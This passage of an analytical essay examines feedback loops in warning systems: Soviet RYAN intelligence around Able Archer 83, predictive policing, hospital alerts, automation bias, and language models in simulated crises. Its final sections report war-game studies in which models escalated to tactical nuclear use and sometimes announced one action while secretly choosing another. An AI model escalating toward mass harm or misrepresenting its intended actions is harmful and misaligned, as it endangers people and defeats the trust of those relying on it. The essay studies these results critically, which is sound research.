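Soviet-bloc intelligence also had much better sources on the exercise than indirect signs such as blood banks and lighted windows, so it had little need to rely on those signs. East German officers knew the script in advance and explained to their superiors that its nuclear phase reflected the aims of the exercise, not NATO's view of the world. The Stasi's spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war. According to an officer of the Soviet General Staff, the military listened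 to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed it would recognise a real order to fire.

Others had challenged the near-miss story before Miles. Those he names include the historian Vojtech Mastny and Gordon Barrass, who had served on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. Barrass wrote that Soviet observers "did not flinch" because they knew they were watching an exercise.

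The retired officials had reasons to play the episode down, and at least one of them may have changed his story. In a 1991 interview, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had been first deputy chief of the General Staff, dismissed Gordievsky's revelations as "self-serving falsifications" and denied that anyone had considered war imminent. But according to the Advisory Board, he called war "imminent" in 1984 and compared the situation in Europe to the weeks before the German invasion of 1941. The source of that remark is not public, and he may also have changed his mind between the exercise and the following year.

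Miles dates the end of the alert to 9 November, the day the exercise script turned to nuclear weapons, and argues that frightened commanders would not have relaxed then. His argument is weaker than it looks, because the Board reports that flights were suspended until the 10th and that the alert was withdrawn by the 11th, when the exercise finished.

### What the leaders feared

There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared falling behind the United States and becoming vulnerable to a first strike. According to the Board, the Soviet armed forces added a readiness condition in January 1983 for a surprise attack already in progress. Submarines on duty became able to launch in 20 minutes instead of hours. The Board also reports that Soviet forces took many of their steps during Able Archer in secret, which would have been of little use to a government that only wanted to frighten Western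 voters. Still, a careful general staff might have done all this as a precaution, without expecting an attack soon.

There is much less evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack in November 1983. General Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered 1983 as a time of great tension but insisted that there was never a war scare. In July 1981, Andropov had similarly told Mielke that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He said it wanted enough superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war".

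Andropov made this remark two months after telling KGB officers to watch for a surprise attack. A warning service may reasonably search for a disaster that its chief thinks unlikely, so RYAN's existence is only weak evidence that he expected an attack. But he was speaking before the airliner was shot down and before Reagan announced his missile defence plan, so we can't infer from the remark what he thought by the time of the exercise. In June 1983 he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that war could come through miscalculation.

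Fischer judged that those who saw genuine fear in the Soviet alert were closer to the truth than those who dismissed it as propaganda. In March 1984, Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether the Soviets really feared the United States or were just huffing and puffing. The National Security Archive thinks both were true, which seems fair.

### Fear before the reports

RYAN cannot have created this fear, because the fear came first. In a secret speech in late 1980, Kryuchkov revealed that the party had warned its intelligence services not to overlook a possible American missile attack. Stations did not receive their first RYAN requirements until November 1981. On the simplest reading, Soviet leaders set up this large reporting programme because they were already afraid.

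RYAN could still have made the fear worse. In the one-line model of a warning office, *a* represents reasons for fear unrelated to RYAN, such as new American missiles, and *g* represents whatever RYAN added. A rise in *a* alone would increase both fear and reporting, since worried leaders ask for more reports. Feedback would also increase both, so the high levels of fear and reporting in 1983 fit either explanation.

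Dated records could show whether RYAN made Soviet leaders more afraid. If it did, weak reports from the stations should have arrived shortly before the leaders raised their estimates of the threat, and the leaders or their staff should have cited those reports. Officials who received RYAN material should have become more alarmed than equally senior officials who did not. If collection changed for an unrelated reason, such as a new reporting deadline, the estimates should have changed too, even when nothing had changed in the West. Nobody has published Politburo records that would allow any of these comparisons.

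The second half of 1984 offers a rough test of whether extra collection reliably raised the alarm, because the KGB set up its RYAN division that July and assigned more people to the work. The Board found that the alarm fell instead. By the middle of the year, officers in London and Moscow sensed that the Centre's guidance on RYAN was becoming ritual. In January 1985 the acting head of the London station tried to discuss the requirement with a senior friend in Moscow, who answered with "a strong Russian expletive".

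The Board lists the absence of an attack among the likely reasons. It also presumes that the search had found no concrete signs of one. If so, the leaders took some reassurance from finding nothing, unlike the imaginary watch office with its longer list. Soviet economic troubles, the departure of several suspicious leaders and hopes of better relations with Washington may have mattered just as much.

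This decline is strong evidence against a runaway loop, in which the alarm would have kept growing unless something had changed the loop itself. RYAN could still have amplified the leaders' fear. With a loop gain of 0.5, it would have doubled their fear while the outside causes lasted, and the fear would have faded as those causes did.

Reporting continued long after the fear had gone. The KGB summaries collected by Schaefer and colleagues run to April 1989, and that summer the collection requirement still ranked third among the KGB's priorities, according to the Board. Large stations such as Washington still had to staff sections for it. In those years officers sent Moscow possible signs of a nuclear attack every month without causing panic. Similar reports from 1983 are therefore poor evidence that their readers were alarmed.

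### The computer's part

The claim that a computer frightened the leaders has the least support. The Board had heard that the Politburo received results from the VRYAN model once a month, but wrote that their effect on the Politburo's thinking was "not clear". It suspected that a numerical score would have appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but no document or witness in the public version of the report confirms this.

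Miles found evidence to the contrary. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, said in 1985 that American computers often mistook geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and he thought Soviet computers were just as suspect. When Petrov dismissed the satellite warning of September 1983, the General Staff accepted his judgment at once, although the system was new and expensive. Since these officers trusted one man's judgment over a satellite warning, they were unlikely to start a war because of an economic index.

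The timing also counts against the claim that RYAN made Soviet leaders more afraid. By 1984 the model's score had reportedly fallen well below the level its designers considered safe. Leaders who relied on it should have grown more frightened that year, yet by the autumn they were moving back towards arms talks. The full series of scores is not public, so the score may have recovered later.

### How close war came

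The Board thought that some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike, and that this could have been extremely dangerous if accidents or faulty intelligence had made the exercise look real. It did not claim that the Soviet Union nearly attacked. American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation. A missile officer recalled that his superiors attributed the higher alert to the national holiday on 7 November.

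Miles argues that a deliberate first strike would have required the Politburo's involvement, and that the Politburo was discussing other things. This makes a planned attack very unlikely. A mistaken launch is harder to rule out, because the Board believed that in an emergency two or three men, or the General Secretary alone, could have given the order. Perroots did not match the Soviet alert with an American one, so the exchange of alerts ended before it could escalate. This avoided a real but probably modest danger, and RYAN's reports have not been shown to have contributed to it.

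Joseph Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's finding that the Warsaw Pact did not take RYAN seriously in 1983, but questions how much its calm response to a familiar annual exercise proves. The exercise may have been too weak a provocation to show how the two sides would have behaved in a worse crisis. He suggests that the Petrov incident is a more revealing test.

Torigian also warns against reconstructing Soviet thinking from American files, and most of the recent releases are American. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) reports that the US State Department deleted war-scare records from its official history of American foreign policy after a 2024 court ruling let the CIA withhold a retrospective analysis of the exercise. The Archive republished the deleted records, along with a CIA study of how Warsaw Pact officers thought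 a nuclear war would begin. Such papers can show what Americans believed about Soviet fear, but the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* concludes that historians need more of the KGB's files to study the fear itself.

The American belief that Soviet leaders were afraid also had consequences. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that someone should tell them nobody intended one. Torigian writes that this belief in a war scare helped lead Reagan to seek a more stable relationship with Moscow.

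## Police and hospital systems that change their own records

Police and hospital systems are easier to study than RYAN because people use them every day. Nobody can rerun 1983 with a smaller RYAN programme to see whether Soviet leaders would have been calmer. Most police and hospital systems are *decision-support systems*, software that ranks, forecasts or recommends while a person formally decides, for example, whom to stop or what to prescribe.

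Even so, the evidence is limited. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, found few independent reviews of predictive policing software, because vendors had not released their raw data. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) notes that few researchers have followed how bias develops over time in real deployments. Most of the policing evidence below therefore comes from simulations, plus one large field trial designed to answer a different question.

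### Oakland's drug records

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, took the algorithm that PredPol had published and ran it on drug crimes from police records in Oakland. The algorithm borrows a model of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. It divides a city into small squares and forecasts the crime rate *λ* in each square at time *t* as

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

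where *tᵢ* is the time of each past crime and *μ* is the square's background rate. A newly recorded crime raises the forecast by *θω* at once, and the extra risk then fades at a speed set by *ω*. Added up over all later days, it comes to *θ*, the number of further crimes the model predicts for each one in the record. An extra discovery also raises *μ* once the software re-estimates it from the square's past counts. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a resident reported the crime or a patrol came across it.

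Lum and Isaac estimated drug use in Oakland without police data by combining a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents matching the city's demographics, with answers to a 2011 national health survey. By this estimate, drug users were spread across the city, roughly in line with where people lived. But drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. Those neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

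They then noted which squares the algorithm would have flagged on each day of 2011. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. (A column for the American Mathematical Society puts it slightly higher among white residents, at just over 15%.)

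No Oakland patrol followed these forecasts. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a post from HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum and Isaac worked, describes what would have happened if the city had used the algorithm. This part of the study doesn't involve a feedback loop, because the algorithm reproduced an imbalance that was already in the records and would have done so even if the extra patrols had found nothing.

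In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac modeled the feedback loop by raising the number of crimes observed in the flagged squares by 20% each day and adding the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the algorithm forecast more and more of the city's drug crime in the squares it had already flagged. This shows that the published algorithm will amplify extra discoveries if there are any, but the 20% increase was an assumption.

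How they added the extra crime also matters. Isaac's doctoral thesis, *Human in the Loop* (2018), describes the same step as a 20% chance each day of discovering additional crime in a flagged square. If each discovery is one crime, this would add about 73 crimes a year to a square that stayed on the list, even if the police had recorded nothing there. If officers instead find 20% more crime than the police really recorded, a flagged square can never show more than 1.2 times its real record.

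Critics objected that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests, that it did not forecast drug crime, and that people do not always take drugs at home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* answers that the Oakland data included incidents without an arrest, and that about 65% of them concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Drug crime was the only type with an independent estimate to compare against. Isaac also cites emails in which PredPol's lobbyist offered the San Francisco police forecasts of drug crime. HRDAG adds that the feedback result would hold even if its map of drug use were wrong, which is true if officers find more crime where they patrol more.

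Police enforcement clearly affects how many drug crimes are recorded. Isaac describes research by Golub and colleagues on New York, where the police moved their enforcement against smoking marijuana in public from transit stations and tourist areas to public housing. Arrests for it rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, and those by the housing police rose from none to 3,769. It is very unlikely that public smoking itself also rose twentyfold.

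### Hot spots from random crime

The Oakland simulation started from lopsided records, so it can't show whether feedback would create a hot spot where none existed. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Chapman and colleagues that tested this with simulated crimes scattered at random. Simulated police went to the ten regions that PredPol's algorithm ranked highest, and hot spots formed within 48 days. No hot spots appeared when the feedback was removed. Semsar and colleagues suspect that the limit of ten regions may have mattered as much as the algorithm, since ten regions had to be ranked highest even if all were equally safe.

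Their own study simulates 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting in January 2019, using the city's real crime data. Each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers detect 75% of crimes and three detect 87.5%. The study compares PredPol's algorithm with *hot spots policing*, which sends officers to wherever past crime was densest. The eight settings vary the number of officers (40 or 400), whether residents' reports are included, and whether the data cover all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

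PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, but its patrols became more unequally distributed between neighbourhoods over the 300 days in all eight. Under simple hot spots policing, inequality grew in six settings with the past month's crime data and in three with a year or more of data. So an ordinary crime map can also produce the feedback loop, though using data from a longer period seems to slow it down.

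The loop pushed PredPol's patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but in most settings towards white neighbourhoods when the data covered all crimes. The bias also eased at times, when residents began reporting more crime in a new area.

None of the eight settings kept the officers' discoveries out of the record, so some of the growing inequality may reflect real changes in where crime happened. The simulation also leaves out any effect of the patrols on crime, although reducing crime is the main reason for sending them.

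### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, reported trials with real officers in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined arrests in the Los Angeles data. Brantingham and Mohler had an interest in the answer because they had turned their research into a company, PredPol, in January 2012, while the trial was running. Isaac, their main critic, had co-written the Oakland study.

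The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, an algorithm and a police analyst each produced a map predicting burglary, car theft or theft from cars in 20 boxes, 500 feet on a side. Officers then received one of the two maps at random, without being told which it was, and patrolled the boxes when they had time to spare. Over 510 test days, they carried the analyst's map on 261 and the algorithm's on 249.

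Total arrests in each division did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, and neither did the racial mix of the people arrested. Inside the boxes, arrests were much higher with the algorithm's map:

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst's map | Arrests in boxes, algorithm's map | Arrests per reported crime, analyst's map | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
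| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The North Hollywood figures allow for its smaller number of algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to better forecasts, since the algorithm's boxes also had about twice as much reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were unchanged or lower. The researchers also found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests inside the boxes.

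The trial was too small to rule out a moderate racial difference. In the three divisions combined, Black people made up 49% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 56% in the algorithm's. With so few arrests, that gap could easily be due to chance.

A larger trial of the same design could still have missed a feedback loop. A loop builds up in police records over weeks or months, and both maps drew on the same records. Anything officers discovered on an algorithm day was on file when the analyst drew the next map. Comparing the two kinds of day therefore cancels out any slow build-up that affected both. The comparison measures the effect of using the algorithm's map that day instead of an analyst's map, which the same loop may have affected.

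Dividing arrests by reported crimes could also hide a loop. If officers with the algorithm's map had found twice as many crimes because they looked harder, and had made twice as many arrests, the ratio would not have changed. The trial's data could have been used to check this, because the algorithm drew its boxes every day, including days when officers carried the other map. If the algorithm had simply chosen better locations, its boxes should have had at least as much crime on days when nobody was directed to patrol them. The arrest study does not report that comparison.

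Finally, the algorithm learned from reports of burglary and car crime, not from arrests, whereas Isaac found that more than 41% of Foothill's arrests during the deployment were for minor offences such as loitering or drug possession. Even a strong racial bias in those arrests could not have fed back into the forecasts.

Isaac reanalysed the arrests inside the boxes per head of population and found a significant racial difference, with a sharp rise among Black residents. His method exaggerates the evidence. Dividing by population cannot change the percentage by which a group's arrests rose, since a police division has the same residents on both kinds of day. But he tested the rates per 100,000 people as if they were numbers of arrests, so nine arrests in a group of 6,000 people counted as 150. In Foothill, the number of Black people arrested in the boxes rose from two to nine.

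He also compared arrest rates before and after the software was introduced, and found the largest increases for Black residents in areas that already had the most recorded crime. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but the study had no comparison group, so other changes in policing could explain it. The thesis gives the same monthly rates, 427 and 644, for two divisions, and neither division's stated percentage increase matches them.

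### Crimes that victims report

Brantingham and colleagues argue that most systems of this kind forecast crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, so any reinforcement would steer police towards places where residents call for help. This argument is stronger than their arrest figures, though they accept that pessimism may be warranted if a system learns from arrests or from offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

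Patrols probably distort records of ordinary crime very little, because most reports come from the public. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene make about 6%. In the earlier urn model of two areas, with crime rates of 11% and 10%, discoveries on that scale would send about 52.5% of patrols to the busier area, which has 52.4% of the crime, and an audit would be unlikely to detect the difference. But drug possession rarely has a victim to call the police, so most of the record depends on where officers look.

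Reports can still give a wrong picture, because people in some places report much less. Isaac cites surveys of American crime victims from 1973 to 2005, in which only 40% of non-fatal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes reached the police, and non-white victims were less likely to report. He also cites British research that found less reporting among unemployed people and those on low incomes. The police also filter the complaints they receive. In the 2024 paper's example from Kensington in London, they tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class.

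Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation in which Akpinar and colleagues tested how uneven crime reporting affects forecasts. The simulation generated artificial crimes for Bogotá, then removed some based on how often victims in each district report crimes. Both forecasting models predicted too few hot spots in districts with low reporting, regardless of the true crime rate.

The Bogotá simulation doesn't include patrols, so it shows a bias but not a feedback loop. If one district always reports half as large a share of its crimes as another, its forecast will be too low every day, but the error won't grow. A loop requires policing to change how much people report.

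There is some evidence that people report more crime where there are more police. In a study of 26 large American cities that Isaac cites, 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.54% higher rate of reporting household theft. If the same relation held between neighbourhoods, and police divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, an area with 10% more crime than its neighbour would end up with about 12% more reports. On a proportional scale, the loop gain would be about 0.15, far below the value of 1 at which the feedback would run away. This estimate is rough at best, because the study compared whole cities and the extra officers may not have caused the extra reporting.

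Policing can also reduce reporting. After Milwaukee police officers beat a man named Frank Jude, emergency calls from the city's minority neighbourhoods fell by about 22,200, according to another study in Isaac's review. Software trained on those calls would have rated the neighbourhoods as safer than before.

*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, used data on serious offences because their reporting is less likely to depend on whether police are around. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's crime records with those of similar areas to find unusual reporting. It does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records, which would require another source of information about crime.

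### Alerts that enter the patient's record

The same concern applies to hospital software. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) warn that clinicians who change their decisions because of an imperfect model also change the outcomes in future data. Several such models were already in everyday use, and nobody knew how well they would perform over time as clinicians acted on their predictions.

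In hospitals, a false alarm can end up recorded as an illness. The software flags a patient for infection, an unsure doctor gives antibiotics to be safe, and the chart lists a suspected infection. When the hospital retrains the software on its charts, the alert counts as correct. This differs from the problem with police patrols because the doctor may have simply deferred to the software, without looking any harder than usual.

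This can build up over time, as in a hypothetical hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients have an infection and doctors eventually diagnose all of them. Each year, the hospital retrains its software to flag as many patients as the previous year's charts listed as infected. In the first year, the software flags 100 patients, 30 of whom are not infected. If doctors record an infection for half of those 30, the charts list 115 infections. The next year, the software flags 115 patients. If the 15 additional alerts are all false and doctors again record an infection for half of the false alarms, the charts list about 122.

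The count settles at 130 because each extra recorded infection produces one extra false alarm and the doctors accept half of those into the charts, a loop gain of 0.5. If the doctors accepted every false alarm, the count would rise by 30 a year until there were no more patients to flag.

The charts would also make the software look more accurate than it was. Once the count had settled, only 54% of its alerts would be correct, but 77% would match the charts. A laboratory test independent of the alert would reveal the gap, provided the hospital also tested patients the software had not flagged.

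### Warnings that prevent the harm

A correct warning can instead make the record understate the threat, because treatment prevents some of the predicted harm. Suppose 80% of patients with a certain pattern of vital signs will have a cardiac arrest without treatment, and 40% with it. The software flags 100 of them and the staff treat them all. Sixty have no arrest, so the record shows 60 false alarms, even though treatment prevented an arrest in 40 of those patients.

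If the hospital retrains the software on these outcomes without recording the treatment, the software will estimate the risk for such patients at 40%. With an alert threshold of 50%, it will stop flagging them. Unless the staff notice the signs themselves, the patients will go untreated and 80% will have an arrest. The next retraining will then bring the alert back. The raid forecasts in the mathematical models alternated for the same reason.

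New software can have the same error even if nobody retrains the old version. Suppose a hospital installs an effective alert for kidney failure. If the hospital trains a model to predict deaths a few years after that, the model will learn from patients whose kidney trouble the staff caught early. It will then underestimate how dangerous the early signs are on a ward without the alert.

The 40% estimate is correct as long as staff keep responding to the alert, but it would be badly wrong if they stopped. Before a hospital drops the alert as a nuisance, it needs to know what would happen without those responses.

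### Which way the loop runs

The direction depends on what people do after an alert and on what goes into the record afterwards.

| Alert | Response | What enters the record | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug hot spot | Officers search people | Drugs they find | Too high |
| Burglary hot spot | Patrols put burglars off | Burglaries that residents report | Too low |
| Possible infection | Doctor defers to the software | Suspected infection | Too high |
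| Likely cardiac arrest | Staff treat the patient in time | Arrests that still happen | Too low |

Each row assumes that the system ignores the response when it learns from the record. The same patrol can increase recorded drug crime by finding drugs and reduce recorded burglary by deterring burglars, so the net effect may differ between crimes on the same street. In a Los Angeles trial, patrols reduced crime by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's map and 3.5% with the analyst's map, though the difference may have been due to chance. A system that learned only from reported burglaries would therefore tend to underestimate the danger in places where its patrols had prevented them.

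In the one-line model of a warning office, prevention makes the loop gain negative. If the score without feedback would be 10 and the gain is −0.5, the score goes from 10 to 5, then 7.5, then 6.25, and settles at about 6.7. A loop like this doesn't make the score grow without limit, but the lower score can lead an office to cut a precaution that is working.

### Burglaries and surprise attacks

Secret preparations for an attack are more like drug offences in Oakland than burglaries in Los Angeles, because there is usually no victim to report them. A warning service learns about many of them only by searching, so it would be unwise to assume that victims' reports will correct its forecasts as well as they correct police forecasts.

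Drug offences are common, though, so most of what officers find when they search harder is real. Their records only exaggerate how much drug crime one neighbourhood has compared with others. Nuclear attacks, by contrast, are so rare that nearly every extra sign of one will have a harmless cause. The military version of the loop could therefore convince people of a danger that does not exist.

A hospital can also test whether its alerts save lives by switching them on in some wards and not in others. When an alarm passes without an attack, a government has no second country to compare with. It also cannot retrain a model of nuclear attacks on past cases, because no attack of the kind it fears has happened. Instead, indicators and earlier assessments feed back into the warning system, and the civilian studies do not estimate the loop gain for those.

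The simulations also do not include an opponent who studies the system. Patients do not hide their symptoms to defeat an alert, and the Los Angeles boxes moved every day, so burglars had little time to learn their locations. A hostile general staff has years to learn what its rival watches, and it can conceal real preparations or stage false ones. More data would not necessarily correct the estimate, because the opponent would have supplied some of it.

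## Experiments with people and language models

In the hospital example, doctors accepted half of the software's false alarms into the charts, and that share determined how far the count of infections rose. Every warning system has a reader, a person or program that receives the estimate and decides whether to accept it or where to look next. The loop gain falls when the reader rejects bad warnings and rises when the reader accepts them or looks only for evidence that supports them. Experimenters can measure this effect directly because they know which warnings are wrong.

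### Following the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the adviser, whether the advice was correct, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

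Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. These figures count every change, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much advice influences people but not how often it misleads them. Many participants also had good reason to listen, because in the untimed practice rounds participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, when guessing would have given 2.5.

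Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the comparison group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including the many in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates are 18.2% and 8.3% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

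If the imaginary hospital's doctors accepted false alarms at those rates, the infection count would settle at about 107 or 103 instead of 130, so either reader would weaken the loop but not stop it.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training made the cadets more discerning, though they accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, so they needed advice less. The paper adjusts for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

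The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which it interprets as a reluctance to trust algorithms. This figure is probably too high. The trial counts, 1,592 and 516, are about what one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant. A participant who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

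Advice would inflate perceived threat only if readers accepted alarming advice more readily than reassuring advice. Neither study's main results separate wrong advice that a friendly aircraft was hostile from wrong advice that a hostile one was friendly. The direction matters because people may reject reassuring advice even when it is correct. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

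### After repeated false alarms

People may respond less to a warning after several false ones, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more once it has failed, even if it is usually reliable. Conversely, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

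This effect can slow a collection loop. The imaginary watch office that added 30 indicators for every extra positive had a loop gain of 1.5. If weary staff added only 15, the gain would fall to 0.75 and a scare would fade. But they would also respond more slowly to real preparations for an attack.

False alarms can reduce people's trust in a warning system only if people find out that the alarms were false. A driver can ask a mechanic about a dashboard light that keeps coming on, but a warning officer may never find out. The aircraft experiments provide little evidence about this because participants received feedback on their accuracy in the practice rounds, before any adviser was involved.

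### Looking for what one expects

A reader can also strengthen a loop by choosing which evidence to look for. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but many people guessed a narrower one, such as "numbers going up by two", and tried only sets that fitted their guess. Those sets also fitted the actual rule, so Wason told them each time that the set was correct.

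Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that looking where a hypothesis predicts a result is often a sensible way to test it. A warning office, likewise, should look for an attack where its signs would appear. Wason's participants went wrong because their tests would have produced the same answer under the true rule as under their own hypothesis. The KGB had the same problem when it watched NATO's alert procedures.

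In a 2009 review of experiments on what people choose to read, Hart and colleagues found that people tend to prefer information that agrees with their existing views. This preference would make a threat seem larger only to someone who already believed in it, and would reassure an optimist.

### Watch officers in a simulated world

*Cybernetic Analysis of a Simulated International Threat System* (Beal, 1974) describes a planned experiment on threat recognition with ten groups of three people at computer terminals. Each person would act as a watch officer for the United States, the Soviet Union or China and follow two years of invented events among twelve countries. The events would lead through a lull and a crisis to a major disturbance unless the participants restrained one another.

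Participants could accuse, warn or threaten each other at any time. The program would periodically score how hostile these exchanges were and whether each person had correctly described the state of the world, then use the scores to choose the next batch of events. Participants would not be told that their own behaviour had affected the events they saw. Beal expected that the longer they watched, "the more they are actually looking at themselves".

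His report describes the design but gives no results, so it doesn't show whether people recognised the danger or their own part in it. The design also tests the loop between rivals more than the collection loop, because hostile behaviour made the simulated world more dangerous, but worried participants could not send anyone to look for more events.

### Language models in simulated crises

In more recent simulations, researchers have replaced the people with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-known early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, each model acted for a country, and the researchers told it that its actions would have real-world consequences. The actions ranged from messages to nuclear strikes. A separate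 model worked out the consequences each day and added them to the next day's prompts.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarizes simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which most of the language models escalated and a few simulations ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict, according to the summary. The models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

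In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose its actual one, which could differ from the announced one. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of one game against itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of its 14, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9.

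King's College London, Payne's university, announced that the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. In the paper, 95% is the share of games in which both sides engaged in "nuclear signaling", which also includes alerts and posturing. The figures for actual use are still very high, and they are stronger evidence than the signaling figure that these models had no strong inhibition about nuclear weapons in this game.

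The models predicted each other's moves, and in games without a deadline GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its rivals' aggression. Since a model can escalate readily without overestimating the threat, a high rate of nuclear use does not show that it would overestimate danger as a warning analyst.

One game is weaker evidence of a cry-wolf effect between machines than it seems. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did. Gemini described this as crying wolf and noted that it might conceal a real strike, but still predicted only a nuclear threat. The game then ended in all-out nuclear war, and Payne treats the prediction as a disastrous misreading. However, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen move with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. By Payne's account, this happened in both games where GPT-5.2 reached all-out war. The details indicate that in this game GPT-5.2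 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which is close to what Gemini predicted.

The same rule affects the main results. Payne's table lists GPT-5.2 as reaching all-out nuclear war in 14% of its games, although the model never chose that. The text explains this, but three footnotes say that GPT-5.2 did choose it. Only Gemini deliberately started an all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

### Prompts, scoring and available moves

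Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons one of the six times it played without a deadline and all eight times it played with one. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. A model facing certain defeat on the final turn of a game also has less to lose than a real government would.

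The scoring may have encouraged escalation too. Every game had a winner, usually by knockout, so a concession that would have kept the peace could still have made a model lose. No model chose any of the eight concessions on a list of 30 possible moves, although random choices would have produced one about a quarter of the time. To test whether the models avoid concessions generally or only when conceding could make them lose, researchers could rerun the same crises with a high score for both sides if they avoid war.

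The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the rules. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* describes earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. It also reports Touchent's finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese. Touchent's paper, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), points out that all of Payne's simulations were in English. Payne's study of 21 games in one language shows that these models can escalate to nuclear use, but it is a poor guide to how often they would do so under other instructions.

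### AI agents that choose their own searches

Payne's models could choose diplomatic and military moves but could not order more intelligence collection. Xiao and Yu (2026) come closer to testing the collection loop in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They studied ten *search agents*, language models that write their own queries, decide which results to open and then answer.

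In the test most relevant to warning, the researchers created 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and events. Each collection balanced documents for and against the right answer to a question. An agent could search or open documents up to eight times in total. The researchers gave it each question twice, once unchanged and once with a user's wrong guess and a request to check it.

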